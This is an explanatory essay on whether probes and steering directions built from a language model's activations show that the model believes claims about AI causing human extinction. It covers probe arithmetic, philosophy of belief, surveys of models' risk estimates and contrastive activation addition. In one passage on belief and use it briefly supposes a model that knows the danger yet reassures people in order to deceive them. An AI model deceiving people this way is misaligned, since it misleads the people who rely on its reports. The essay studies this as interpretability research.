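# Representing and endorsing claims about AI danger inside language models

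## How claims about AI danger are read from a model's activations

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its predictions from them. Researchers can copy those numbers while the model runs and search them for information about the text. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true or whether a restaurant review is favourable.

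Suppose a researcher collects sentences like "advanced AI could cause human extinction" and sentences like "AI poses no such threat", runs them through a model, and trains a probe on the activations to tell the two groups apart. The probe works even on sentences left out of its training. Someone reads the result and concludes that the model believes AI could cause human extinction.

An AI-danger claim is a statement that AI could or will cause catastrophic harm, such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The probe shows that the model *encodes* such a claim, which means that its activations contain information about what the text says that a probe can recover. To *endorse* the claim, the model would have to represent it as true from its own standpoint and rely on it in answers, inferences and choices. The model may endorse the extinction claim, but it could also represent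 the difference between the two groups of texts while treating the claim as false or holding no view on it, just as a librarian can sort books for and against astrology whatever she thinks of it. Inferring endorsement from encoding requires five separate premises, all of which must hold.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The three mid-sized models studied in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) have between 32 and 48 layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of processing each token on its own. The *activation* at a given token and layer, usually written h, is the token's starting list plus everything the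 blocks have added so far. In a real model, it holds several thousand numbers.

One sentence therefore yields many activations, and the researcher has to choose which to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false factual statements. They read the activation above the full stop, where information about the whole statement seemed to collect. When they read it above the last word instead, the main differences sometimes came from the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not. The choice of layer matters too. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe to compare layers and found that classes grew steadily easier to separate in deeper ones. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer a little under halfway up.

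What an activation contains depends on how the developer trained the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of human writing, which includes warnings about AI, rebuttals of those warnings, opinion surveys and many novels about murderous computers. Recognizing that an editorial is alarmed helps the model predict how it will continue, so pretraining alone should produce activations that distinguish alarm from reassurance. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant, which is a character, or persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default form of this persona to a direction in activation space, and some prompts and conversations push the model away from that direction.

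### A probe in two dimensions

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The list of weights, w, is a *direction* in activation space, and the score is higher for activations that lie further along it. A logistic function, σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1.

Here is a miniature version, with invented sentences and invented activations of two numbers each.

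| Sentence | Group | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction. | danger | (4, 1) | 4 |
| Humanity may lose control of AI for good. | danger | (5, 3) | 9 |
| Superintelligent machines could wipe us out. | danger | (3, 2) | 2 |
| AI poses no threat to human survival. | reassurance | (1, 2) | −4 |
| People will always be able to switch AI off. | reassurance | (0, 0) | −9 |
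| Fears of an AI catastrophe are baseless. | reassurance | (2, 1) | −2 |

The simplest way to find a direction is to average each group and subtract. The danger sentences average (4, 2) and the reassuring ones (1, 1), so w = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). A natural choice for the constant b puts the zero point halfway between the two averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does. The halfway point is (2.5, 1.5), where w·h = 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 9, so b = −9. The last column shows the resulting scores, which are above zero for every danger sentence and below zero for every reassuring one.

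Suppose a new sentence, "A senator warned that AI could end the human race," has the activation (3, 1). Its score is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 9 = 1, which the logistic function converts to 0.73.

The 0.73 is the probe's rough estimate of the probability that the sentence belongs with the danger group. It is not the model's estimate of the chance that AI will end the human race, or that the senator is right. The figure depends on the scale of w and b. Doubling both would raise it to 0.88, even though every sentence would stay on the same side of zero and in the same order. Logistic regression at least fits this scale to the labels, which a plain difference of averages does not do.

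Partly for this reason, researchers often judge a probe by how it ranks texts. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one danger text and one reassuring text in which the danger text scores higher. In the table, the danger text scores higher in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Suppose the table also had a reassuring sentence that uses alarming words, "It is a myth that AI could cause human extinction", with an activation of (4, 0). It would score 3, above one of the danger sentences, and the AUROC would drop to 11 out of 12, or 0.92. Chance would give 0.5, and a probe that scores every reassuring text above every danger text gets 0. The test should use texts that the probe was not trained on. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled texts, so some direction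 will separate the training texts almost regardless of how she labelled them.

The same six sentences can also yield a different direction. Within each group, the two numbers in h tend to rise and fall together, so a probe can use the second to cancel some of the noise in the first. The standard formula for this, the Fisher discriminant, gives w = (5, −1). This direction separates the group averages by 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for the plain difference. It gives the second number a negative weight, even though that number is higher on average for the danger sentences. The phrase "the danger direction" is therefore imprecise, because two reasonable methods applied to the same data can give the same number weights of opposite sign.

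### Steering, and why the best probe is a poor lever

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model does. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and observe the output. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds its direction from 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that do not, then adds it at every step as the model writes. In the miniature example, adding w = (3, 1) once to "AI poses no threat to human survival" moves the activation from (1, 2) to (4, 3) and the score from −4 to 6. The score would rise this way with any w, so the experiment tests how the addition affects what the model writes next.

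Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for changing it. They tried directions ranging from the plain difference of averages to a noise-cancelling one. Stronger pushes have more side effects, so they compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each push altered the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction differed from the best probe and was closer to the plain difference. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Neither concept concerns AI danger, so the finding carries over by analogy, but the reason for it is general. A probe benefits from anything that correlates with the label, including features that would barely affect the model's behaviour if altered.

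Steering can still have large effects. In the same work, steering models toward "unknown" on factual questions made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept repeating the same wrong answer.

### What a high score shows

The senator's sentence scored on the danger side because it resembles the danger sentences in whatever feature the probe learned to detect. Ideally that feature is *stance*, the side a text takes on a claim, regardless of who is speaking or whether the model agrees. The score did not measure the model's agreement, because the researcher labelled the sentences by what they say and the probe learned to reproduce her labels.

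A high AUROC should not be very surprising. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of models under conflicting instructions, calls an accurate linear direction "the prior expectation, not a surprise", because a model that can produce both outcomes must encode the difference between them somewhere. The same argument applies to claims about AI danger. Any competent model can write an alarmed or a dismissive essay about AI on request, and it could hardly do so if its activations did not encode which one it was writing.

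In the same study, a classifier given only descriptive facts about each prompt, such as the type of constraint in dispute, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, where guessing would give 0.50. The activation probe peaked at 0.97, so it should be credited with a gain of 17 points over the simple classifier rather than 47 over chance. For claims about AI danger, the baseline might be a list of frightening words, which would probably sort a good share of the sentences correctly too. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, already warned about limitations of this general kind when most probes were used to study grammar.

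### What models answer when asked

An alternative to reading activations is to ask the model directly. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI will one day bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each model had to return a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the answers.

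The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question varied much more, with a median of 5% and a middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Averaging explains a little of this difference, because each model's figure is an average of repeated answers, while each researcher answered only once. Judging by Kauk's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

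When asked about the cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure between developers or states in 10%. They chose from a fixed list, so this does not show what they would have named unprompted. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, rising from about 7% for a cheap but otherwise typical model to about 13% for an expensive one. Newer models did not give higher figures than older ones, but they agreed with each other more closely.

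Kauk advises against treating the agreement among the 241 models as independent evidence. The models learned from overlapping text, which may well have included this question and its published results. Kauk found a word such as "survey", "experts" or "researchers" in 18% of the explanations. That count is crude, because a model can mention experts without having drawn on them or draw on them without mentioning them, but it fits the suspicion that the models are repeating an average of what people have written. The models' figure of 10% does not track any single poll, however. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes a newer round of the researcher survey in which the median had risen to the same 10%. The organisers published that round only in September 2026, and about half of Kauk's models came out before March of that year, so at least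 those models cannot have taken the number from its publication.

Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs". Even taken at face value, an answer of 10% leaves the original question open, because it is consistent both with accepting that AI *could* cause human extinction and with denying that it *will*. A probe trained on a mixture of "could" and "will" sentences would blur that difference. The model may have recalled the 10% from a survey, settled on a figure that sounds responsible because its later training rewarded measured answers, or produced a number only because the prompt required one. It may also have drawn on some internal estimate of the risk that shapes its other answers as well. All of these would produce the same 0.10, so researchers turn to the activations in the hope of telling them apart.

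## What it means to encode a claim, represent it as true and endorse it

A researcher who examines a model's internals to find out what produced its answer of 10% needs to know what to look for. A model can relate to the sentence "Advanced AI could cause human extinction" in at least six ways, and only one of them is endorsement.

At a minimum, the model encodes the topic, so its activations differ between an article about AI and extinction and an article about tulips. It may also encode whether a text is for or against the claim. Representing that somebody holds the claim is different, because that is a fact about a person. To represent the claim as true, the model needs an internal state that marks it as correct, not just as mentioned, likely or requested. The model can also assert the claim in a role, such as when a user asks for a sermon by a doomsday preacher. To endorse the claim, the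 model must both represent it as true from its own standpoint and rely on it.

Four short texts show how some of these come apart.

| Text | Stance on the claim | Who holds the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction. | for | the writer, presumably |
| The senator thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, but he is wrong. | against | the senator |
| Nobody on the committee thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, but it could. | for | the writer, but not the committee |
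| Suppose that advanced AI could cause human extinction. | none | nobody |

The four texts share a topic, but the stance and the believer change from row to row. Whether advanced AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on which text the model reads, so a model with a settled view on that question would keep it across all four. A score that drops between the first row and the second is therefore at most an assessment of each sentence as a whole, not a direct measure of the model's view of the claim.

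### Content, force and attitude

Logicians have had a notation for part of this since 1879, when Gottlob Frege published a formal script that kept the content of a statement apart from the act of judging it true. A horizontal stroke in front of a formula presents a content. A vertical stroke added to it, giving the sign ⊢, marks the content as judged true. Frege needed both because people constantly use contents that they do not assert. Consider this argument:

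If advanced AI could cause human extinction, governments should license it. Advanced AI could cause human extinction. So governments should license it.

The clause about extinction occurs twice. The speaker asserts it only in the second sentence, so a person who thinks AI is harmless can still agree with the first. The clause must have the same content both times for the conclusion to follow.

In a late essay, Frege separated grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and making that judgement known by asserting it. An actor on a stage only appears to assert. The philosopher Donald Davidson later objected that no written sign could guarantee a real assertion, because every actor and joker would use it too. The objection also applies to language models, because an internal state that accompanies confident assertion in ordinary answers may well accompany it in the preacher's sermon.

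Philosophers also distinguish several unspoken attitudes a person can take to a claim. Entertaining the extinction claim means having it in mind without taking a side. Believing it means regarding it as true, as *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines the word. Accepting it is more like deciding to treat the question as closed for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a scientist who builds her research on a theory she does not think is literally true. It also describes the reverse case, a climber who believes a ladder is stable but does not accept it until he has checked, because so much depends on it.

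An instruction such as "Assume throughout that advanced AI could cause human extinction" may lead a model to reason from the claim in every answer. Within that conversation, this behavior could look just like belief, but it would be closer to acceptance and might disappear once the instruction is removed.

### The argument from probe to endorsement

The inference from a successful danger probe to endorsement can now be set out in full.

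1. A direction in the model's activations separates texts that assert AI danger from texts that deny it.
2. So the model encodes the difference in content between them.
3. What the direction tracks is truth by the model's lights.
4. The model uses that state as a belief is used.
5. The state belongs to the model's own standpoint, and not to a character's.

Therefore the model endorses the claim that AI is dangerous.

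The probe result is premise 1. It also gives good support to premise 2, once the researcher has ruled out simpler explanations, such as the probe responding to a list of frightening words. Even then, premise 2 is a modest claim. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, compare a store of information to animal tracks in snow. A walker can learn from the tracks which animals have passed, even though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

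The probe result does not support premise 3, even if the model marks sentences as true or false in its activations and the danger probe has found that mark. If the model represents the extinction claim as true, the danger sentences carry the "true" mark and the reassuring sentences carry the "false" one. If it represents the claim as false, the marks are swapped. The probe works equally well in both cases, because the researcher's labels determine which end of the direction counts as danger. She would therefore get a perfect AUROC whether the model represents the claim as true or as false. She would also get one if the model represents it as neither and its activations only register what each text says.

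Testing premise 4 requires a different kind of experiment, because a probe reads a copy of the activations without changing the model's processing, so it cannot show what the later layers do with the state. For premise 5, the labels record what each sentence claims and do not distinguish the model's standpoint from the preacher's.

Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who gives premises 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 80% each, conditional on the ones before, should give all three together only 51%. If one of them failed, the model might still endorse the claim, but the probe would no longer be a reason to think so.

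### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Premises 3 and 4 require an internal state that meets certain conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The paper leaves open whether any language model has such a representation.

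Accuracy means that the representation is correct on questions the model should be able to answer. The reasoning is that if a model has beliefs, the true ones should help explain why it performs so well. The extinction claim cannot be used to test accuracy, because nobody knows whether it is true. For similar reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about free will and Keynesian economics, and the forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence within a decade. A researcher can test settled facts from the same area, such as "At least half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more", and then extrapolate to the extinction claim.

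High accuracy on settled facts is not enough to show that a probe will track truth on the extinction claim. In a list of settled facts, the true statements also tend to be the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online, so a probe may have learned any of these three properties. The properties no longer coincide for the extinction claim, which nobody can look up and on which scientists disagree. Such probes have failed after much simpler changes. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of one type of probe fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

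A coherent representation assigns compatible probabilities to related sentences. If "Advanced AI could cause human extinction" gets 0.7, then "Advanced AI could not cause human extinction" should get about 0.3, and "Human extinction could result from advanced AI" should get about 0.7. The stronger claim that advanced AI *will* cause human extinction should get no more than 0.7. Adding "and Paris is in France" to any of these sentences should barely change its probability. Researchers can check these relationships without knowing anything about the future of AI, which makes coherence an attractive test for contested claims.

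However, a probe could pass every one of these coherence checks if it had found the model's representation of what a pessimist thinks about AI, or of what is true in a novel where machines exterminate humanity. A thoughtful pessimist's opinions are coherent, and so are the facts in a well-plotted novel.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities and chemistry should also do so for statements about AI, with the same end meaning "true". Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips between subjects as a different decoding scheme. This condition matters a great deal for claims about AI danger because it would let a researcher use a direction found on subjects with known answers to interpret a subject without them. It would also establish which end of the direction means "true", which the danger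 probe's own labels cannot do.

They see some weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's work, where the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. They also admit that the condition is partly a matter of convenience, since a model might represent truth differently for each subject, and researchers would then struggle to read it. Uniformity is also not enough to show that a direction represents truth. A single direction might instead capture, in every subject, whether a sentence sounds as if it came from a reference book.

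The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and observing how the model's output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model advises someone who is leaving the house in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, the advice should get worse. Similarly, a researcher could push the representation of the extinction claim toward false and ask the model whether a laboratory should pay for a reliable off-switch. If the model had been relying on the claim, it should now give the off-switch less weight.

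But pushing along a direction that encodes only stance might produce the same change by making the text sound less alarmed. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can say in advance what a belief should make a model do without knowing the model's aims. A model that took the extinction claim to be true would warn people about it if it aimed to be honest, but if it aimed to deceive, it might reassure them, and having the facts right would help it deceive them.

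Each condition rules out some cases that the others allow, which is the reason to require all four. Even together, they do not establish premise 5. A model playing the preacher might represent his opinions coherently and in a form that can be decoded the same way in every subject, get mundane facts right because the preacher knows them too, and use these representations to write the sermon.

### Recovering the attitude as well as the content

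Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude. The proposition is what a sentence expresses, and the attitude is how someone relates to it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of AI systems need to recover both, which makes Frege's distinction a practical problem for them.

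Detecting which concepts are active in a system is not enough to tell what it represents, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a danger probe that responds to AI and extinction in the same sentence might score both "Advanced AI could wipe out humans" and "Humans could wipe out advanced AI" as danger, because they use the same concepts. Chalmers describes a method that recovers whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. It uses separate probes to find the names and countries in a text, and another to match each name to its country.

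Identifying the proposition a model represents does not establish the model's attitude toward it. The model could predict that advanced AI causes human extinction, suppose it to answer a hypothetical question, or have it as a goal. A safety engineer would want to react very differently to each, but a danger probe may give all three the same score.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term target. A thought log is a running record of a system's attitudes, and each entry gives the attitude, the proposition and, where it applies, a degree of confidence. The log of a model reviewing a laboratory's safety plan might contain a supposition that the off-switch fails, a judgement with confidence 0.1 that advanced AI will cause human extinction, and a goal of giving the laboratory an accurate estimate. No existing method produces such a log reliably. Probes have to be retrained for nearly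 every proposition, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them from belief-like attitudes to goals. Written chains of reasoning already express attitudes in words, but they are often inaccurate about the model's internal processing.

He also explains why a probe alone is such weak evidence of what a state represents. Theories of mental content tend to appeal to two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with, so a cell in the eye's pathways might represent edges because it fires when they are present. Under the use principle, a state represents what it causes the system to deal with. Many recent theories combine the two. Training a probe gives evidence only about information, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to get evidence about use.

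His example is a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to detect whether a given square held a black or white tile. They then edited the activations so that a black tile read as white, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The researchers could look at the board to see where the tiles were, but no one can check the extinction claim that directly.

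Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs from current judgements. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, such standing beliefs lie in the weights, the numbers set by training, while the activations hold the system's current judgements. A probe that reads activations can therefore detect a judgement as it happens, but it could miss a standing belief that the model isn't using to process the current text.

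### Belief without an inner marker

The discussion so far has assumed that holding a belief makes some difference inside the believer. Many philosophers disagree, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. A person who believes the extinction claim will tend to agree with it when asked, be surprised by strong evidence against it, accept what follows from it and take it into account in her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

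The standard objection to dispositionalism is that behaviour may not reflect belief. In 1937, a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. A model trained never to sound alarmed about AI would be in a similar position. Some dispositionalists answer by also counting private reactions, such as conclusions the Muscovite draws silently. On that version, activations become relevant again because researchers could look for silent inferences in them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience, from a wide form that includes dispositions to have it. On the wide form, a researcher might have to know whether a model is conscious before she could say what it believes. *AI Wellbeing* finds that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires on almost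 all of the theories it surveys.

*Interpretationists*, the best known of whom are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system believes whatever an observer has to attribute to it to make good sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on a version of this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, of which three were different ways of asking how likely something was and 13 required a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

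They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)). The values of α and β can differ from one question to the next, but a higher z always has to make "yes" more likely. If the z inferred from some of a model's answers predicts the rest, then talk of belief is doing some work.

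A single hidden number predicted the most capable models' decisions well. When a model answered the same question in two different cases, the predictions put the two answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the full method's predictive power. The weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions depended more on how the question framed the choice.

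The method could be adapted to test the models' answer of 10%, although none of these cases concerns AI danger. Some of Smolin and Wilder's questions state that missing a real case is r times as bad as a false alarm. A consistent agent should then act whenever its probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4 and 5% for r = 19. A model that really gives catastrophe a 10% chance should turn down a precaution at r = 4 and take it at r = 19. If it took the precaution both times or neither time, either its choices would not depend on the 10% or it would not be following the stated ratio, which weaker models often had trouble doing.

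Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. One of their reasons was that a bet means little to a system that cannot collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder weakened that reason by finding that the best models still answer hypothetical bets in line with their stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, however, that a sceptic can accept all their predictions and still deny that z is a belief.

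Their results also complicate premise 5. They had two models write several independent lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. If z is a belief, it belongs partly to the model and partly to a particular run, so "the model's own standpoint" may not refer to a single thing.

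### Doubts that language models believe anything

Philosophers known as eliminativists think that belief is part of a folk theory of the mind that science will eventually discard, for people as well as machines. Other critics deny beliefs only to language models, arguing that these systems only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's objective with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and in the process humans came to track the truth on many subjects.

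Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that language models represent the world, and ask what would make those representations correct. Being false makes a belief defective, but not a daydream. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to help predict text, and a false representation that predicted text well would serve that purpose. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only ordinary pretraining do not generally have beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers could give the internal states a new purpose and turn some of them into beliefs.

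If they are right, the same danger probe with the same AUROC would mean less in a pretrained model than in the assistant built from it. The extinction claim is difficult even in the assistant. Hofweber and colleagues worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and raters cannot check whether this claim is true.

The comparison with evolution may weaken this argument too. If the objective of pretraining settles what a model's states are for, the objective of evolution would seem to settle what human states are for. A human belief would then be correct whenever it helped its owner to reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that perception ties human states to the truth, since they think a camera might do the same for a model.

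For models that do have beliefs, they propose a measure of strength that needs no probe. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probability the model gives to every way of saying yes, which they call as(p), and to every way of saying no, ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked about the extinction claim and assigns probability 0.3 to forms of "yes", 0.1 to forms of "no", and 0.6 to evasions such as "As an AI, I cannot comment". Its credence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This measure is unreliable if the model has learned to lie, because it depends on what the model would say.

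They also separate credence from beliefs about probability. A model could be almost certain that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, perhaps because it has learned that experts say so. That is different from having a credence of 0.1 that the catastrophe will happen. The distinction matters for the survey answers because a model could answer "10%" in either case.

Chalmers offers a way to study what models represent without settling whether they have minds. Even a thermostat, in a thin sense, represents the temperature and has a goal. Researchers can ask whether a model acts on a picture of the world that includes the extinction claim, and leave open whether that picture counts as belief.

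### What a probe result means on each view

How much a probe result matters depends on which of these views is right. The table adds the *representationalists*, who hold that a belief is an inner representation that plays the right role. Probes are therefore most relevant on their view.

| View of belief | If a danger probe succeeds | If a probe for truth fails on AI danger |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalist | The model carries the content; its role remains open | Some evidence against belief, if the probe could have found the marker |
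| Dispositionalist | Little follows until someone connects the state to what the model does | Little follows if the model consistently acts as though the claim were true |
| Interpretationist | It matters only if it helps to predict behaviour | No objection, if attributing the belief predicts behaviour well |
| Belief requires truth as its standard | Information without belief in an ordinary pretrained model; an open question after further training | Expected in a pretrained model, though it could have other causes |
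| Eliminativist | The model carries information, and there is no further question about belief | The same |

Dispositionalists and interpretationists do not need the first three premises. They could argue from the model's conduct alone that it endorses a claim, but they would still have to show that the conduct was not part of a role.

The failure column concerns a probe for truth. Any competent model encodes stance, so a danger probe that failed would mainly cast doubt on the experiment. It would be more interesting if a truth direction worked on cities, chemistry and medicine but gave the extinction claim and its denial about the same score. The model might not represent the claim as true or false, or it might represent truth differently for forecasts or in a layer the researcher did not read. A representationalist would also have to consider that a model can behave as if it followed a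 rule without representing that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, a habit that emerges from its other strategies. A model's caution about AI could emerge in the same way, leaving no marker for a probe to find.

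## Directions built from statements about AI danger

Several steering studies have already built directions from statements about AI danger, usually as one topic among dozens. They test the first two premises, which are that a direction separates texts asserting AI danger from texts denying it, and that the model therefore encodes the difference. The results depend heavily on how the researcher assembles the two groups of texts.

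### A thousand statements about existential risk

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a collection of 154 sets of test questions. One set, "believes-AIs-are-not-an-existential-threat-to-humanity", contains 1,000 items. Perez and colleagues prompted a language model to write statements that a person with this view would agree with and statements that such a person would reject. A second model then filtered out the ones that did not fit.

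Each item contains the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and the options Yes and No. One answer *matches* the view in the set's name, which is that AI poses no existential threat. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an item with the statement that it is very important for AI research to consider existential threats from AI and to work on avoiding them. Someone who sees no such threat would presumably disagree, so the matching answer is No. A direction that runs from the non-matching answers to the matching ones therefore points toward denying the threat, and a researcher who wants a danger direction has to reverse it.

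The printed statement recommends a kind of research, so it is not an AI-danger claim in the strict sense. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could agree with it, while someone who thinks extinction is unavoidable might reject it as pointless. The set therefore tests a general attitude toward AI risk, and the claim that AI could cause extinction is only one part of that attitude. The question also asks what the model would *say*, which is not quite the same as asking what is true.

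### From paired answers to a direction

Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns such items into a steering direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested it on 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, follows their selection and covers 36 datasets, including the one on AI danger. Both studies used Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model with 32 layers, and read its activations, each made up of 4,096 numbers, at layer 13.

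1. Write out an item so that it ends with "Answer:" and an opening bracket, which means the next token should be the letter of an option.
2. Make two copies. Add the letter of the matching answer to one and the letter of the non-matching answer to the other.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at the added letter.
4. Subtract the non-matching activation from the matching one.
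5. Do this for many items (250 in Braun's case) and average the differences.

In symbols, the direction is

s = (1/N) · Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its matching and non-matching answers, a is the activation and N is the number of items. To steer, the researcher adds λ·s to the activations while the model answers a new item. On this dataset, a positive λ should push the answers toward reassurance and a negative λ toward danger.

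As in the miniature example, the formula gives the same result as subtracting one group average from the other, but here every statement appears in both groups. Step 4 therefore removes anything the activation holds about the statement alone, such as its topic or how frightening it sounds. The remaining difference must come from the answer or from how the answer combines with the statement.

The matching answer may be "Yes" under the letter A for one item and "No" under the letter B for the next. If most matching answers happened to be "No", the direction would partly represent the word "no". Tan and colleagues therefore randomised the options so that each word and each letter was the matching one equally often. To see why this should help, suppose that the difference in step 4 has three parts, one for stance, one for the word and one for the letter.

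| Matching answer | Difference (stance, word, letter) |
|---|---|
| Yes, under A | (1, 4, 3) |
| Yes, under B | (1, 4, −3) |
| No, under A | (1, −4, 3) |
| No, under B | (1, −4, −3) |
| Average | (1, 0, 0) |

In each pair, the word and the letter matter much more than stance, but they cancel in the average. Balancing also ensures that neither the word, the letter, nor the statement alone predicts whether an answer is the matching one. A direction that sorted new answers correctly would therefore show that the model had combined the statement with the answer and represented which side the combination is on. That would be good evidence for premise 2, and better than a probe on separate alarming and reassuring sentences could give.

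Like the danger probe's success, it would still not reveal which side the model itself favours. The model's inclination shows up in a different quantity,

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where the logit of a token is the raw score that the model gives it as a possible next token. If m is −2 on an AI-danger item, the model gives the non-matching answer, the one that takes the danger seriously, about e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of the other. Two models could have opposite values of m on every item and produce much the same direction s. Anyone interested in the view a model states should therefore look at m before any steering, although m only records what the model would answer.

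### How reliably the directions steer

Steering is meant to raise m when λ is positive and lower it when λ is negative. Tan and colleagues measured m at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the *steerability*. For every behaviour they tested, the slope varied widely between items. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the items, so steering pushed those answers the wrong way.

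Braun found the same for about a third of all items, and for between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. The AI-danger dataset lies somewhere in that range. In the six datasets that steered best, m rose by an average of between 2.1 and 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. Even a rise of that size may not change the answer. If m starts at −5, a rise of 3 leaves it at −2, where the other answer is still clearly more likely.

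Balancing the options was not enough. Tan and colleagues found that the models were easier to steer when the matching answer was a particular word or letter, even though the training data contained no such preference. Steering toward "Yes" tended to work better than steering toward "No", while the favoured letter varied between datasets. These preferences explained much of the variation between items in some datasets and little of it in others. An average can remove two of the three parts in the toy example because the parts add up, but in a real model the effect of stance seems to depend on the word and the letter that express it.

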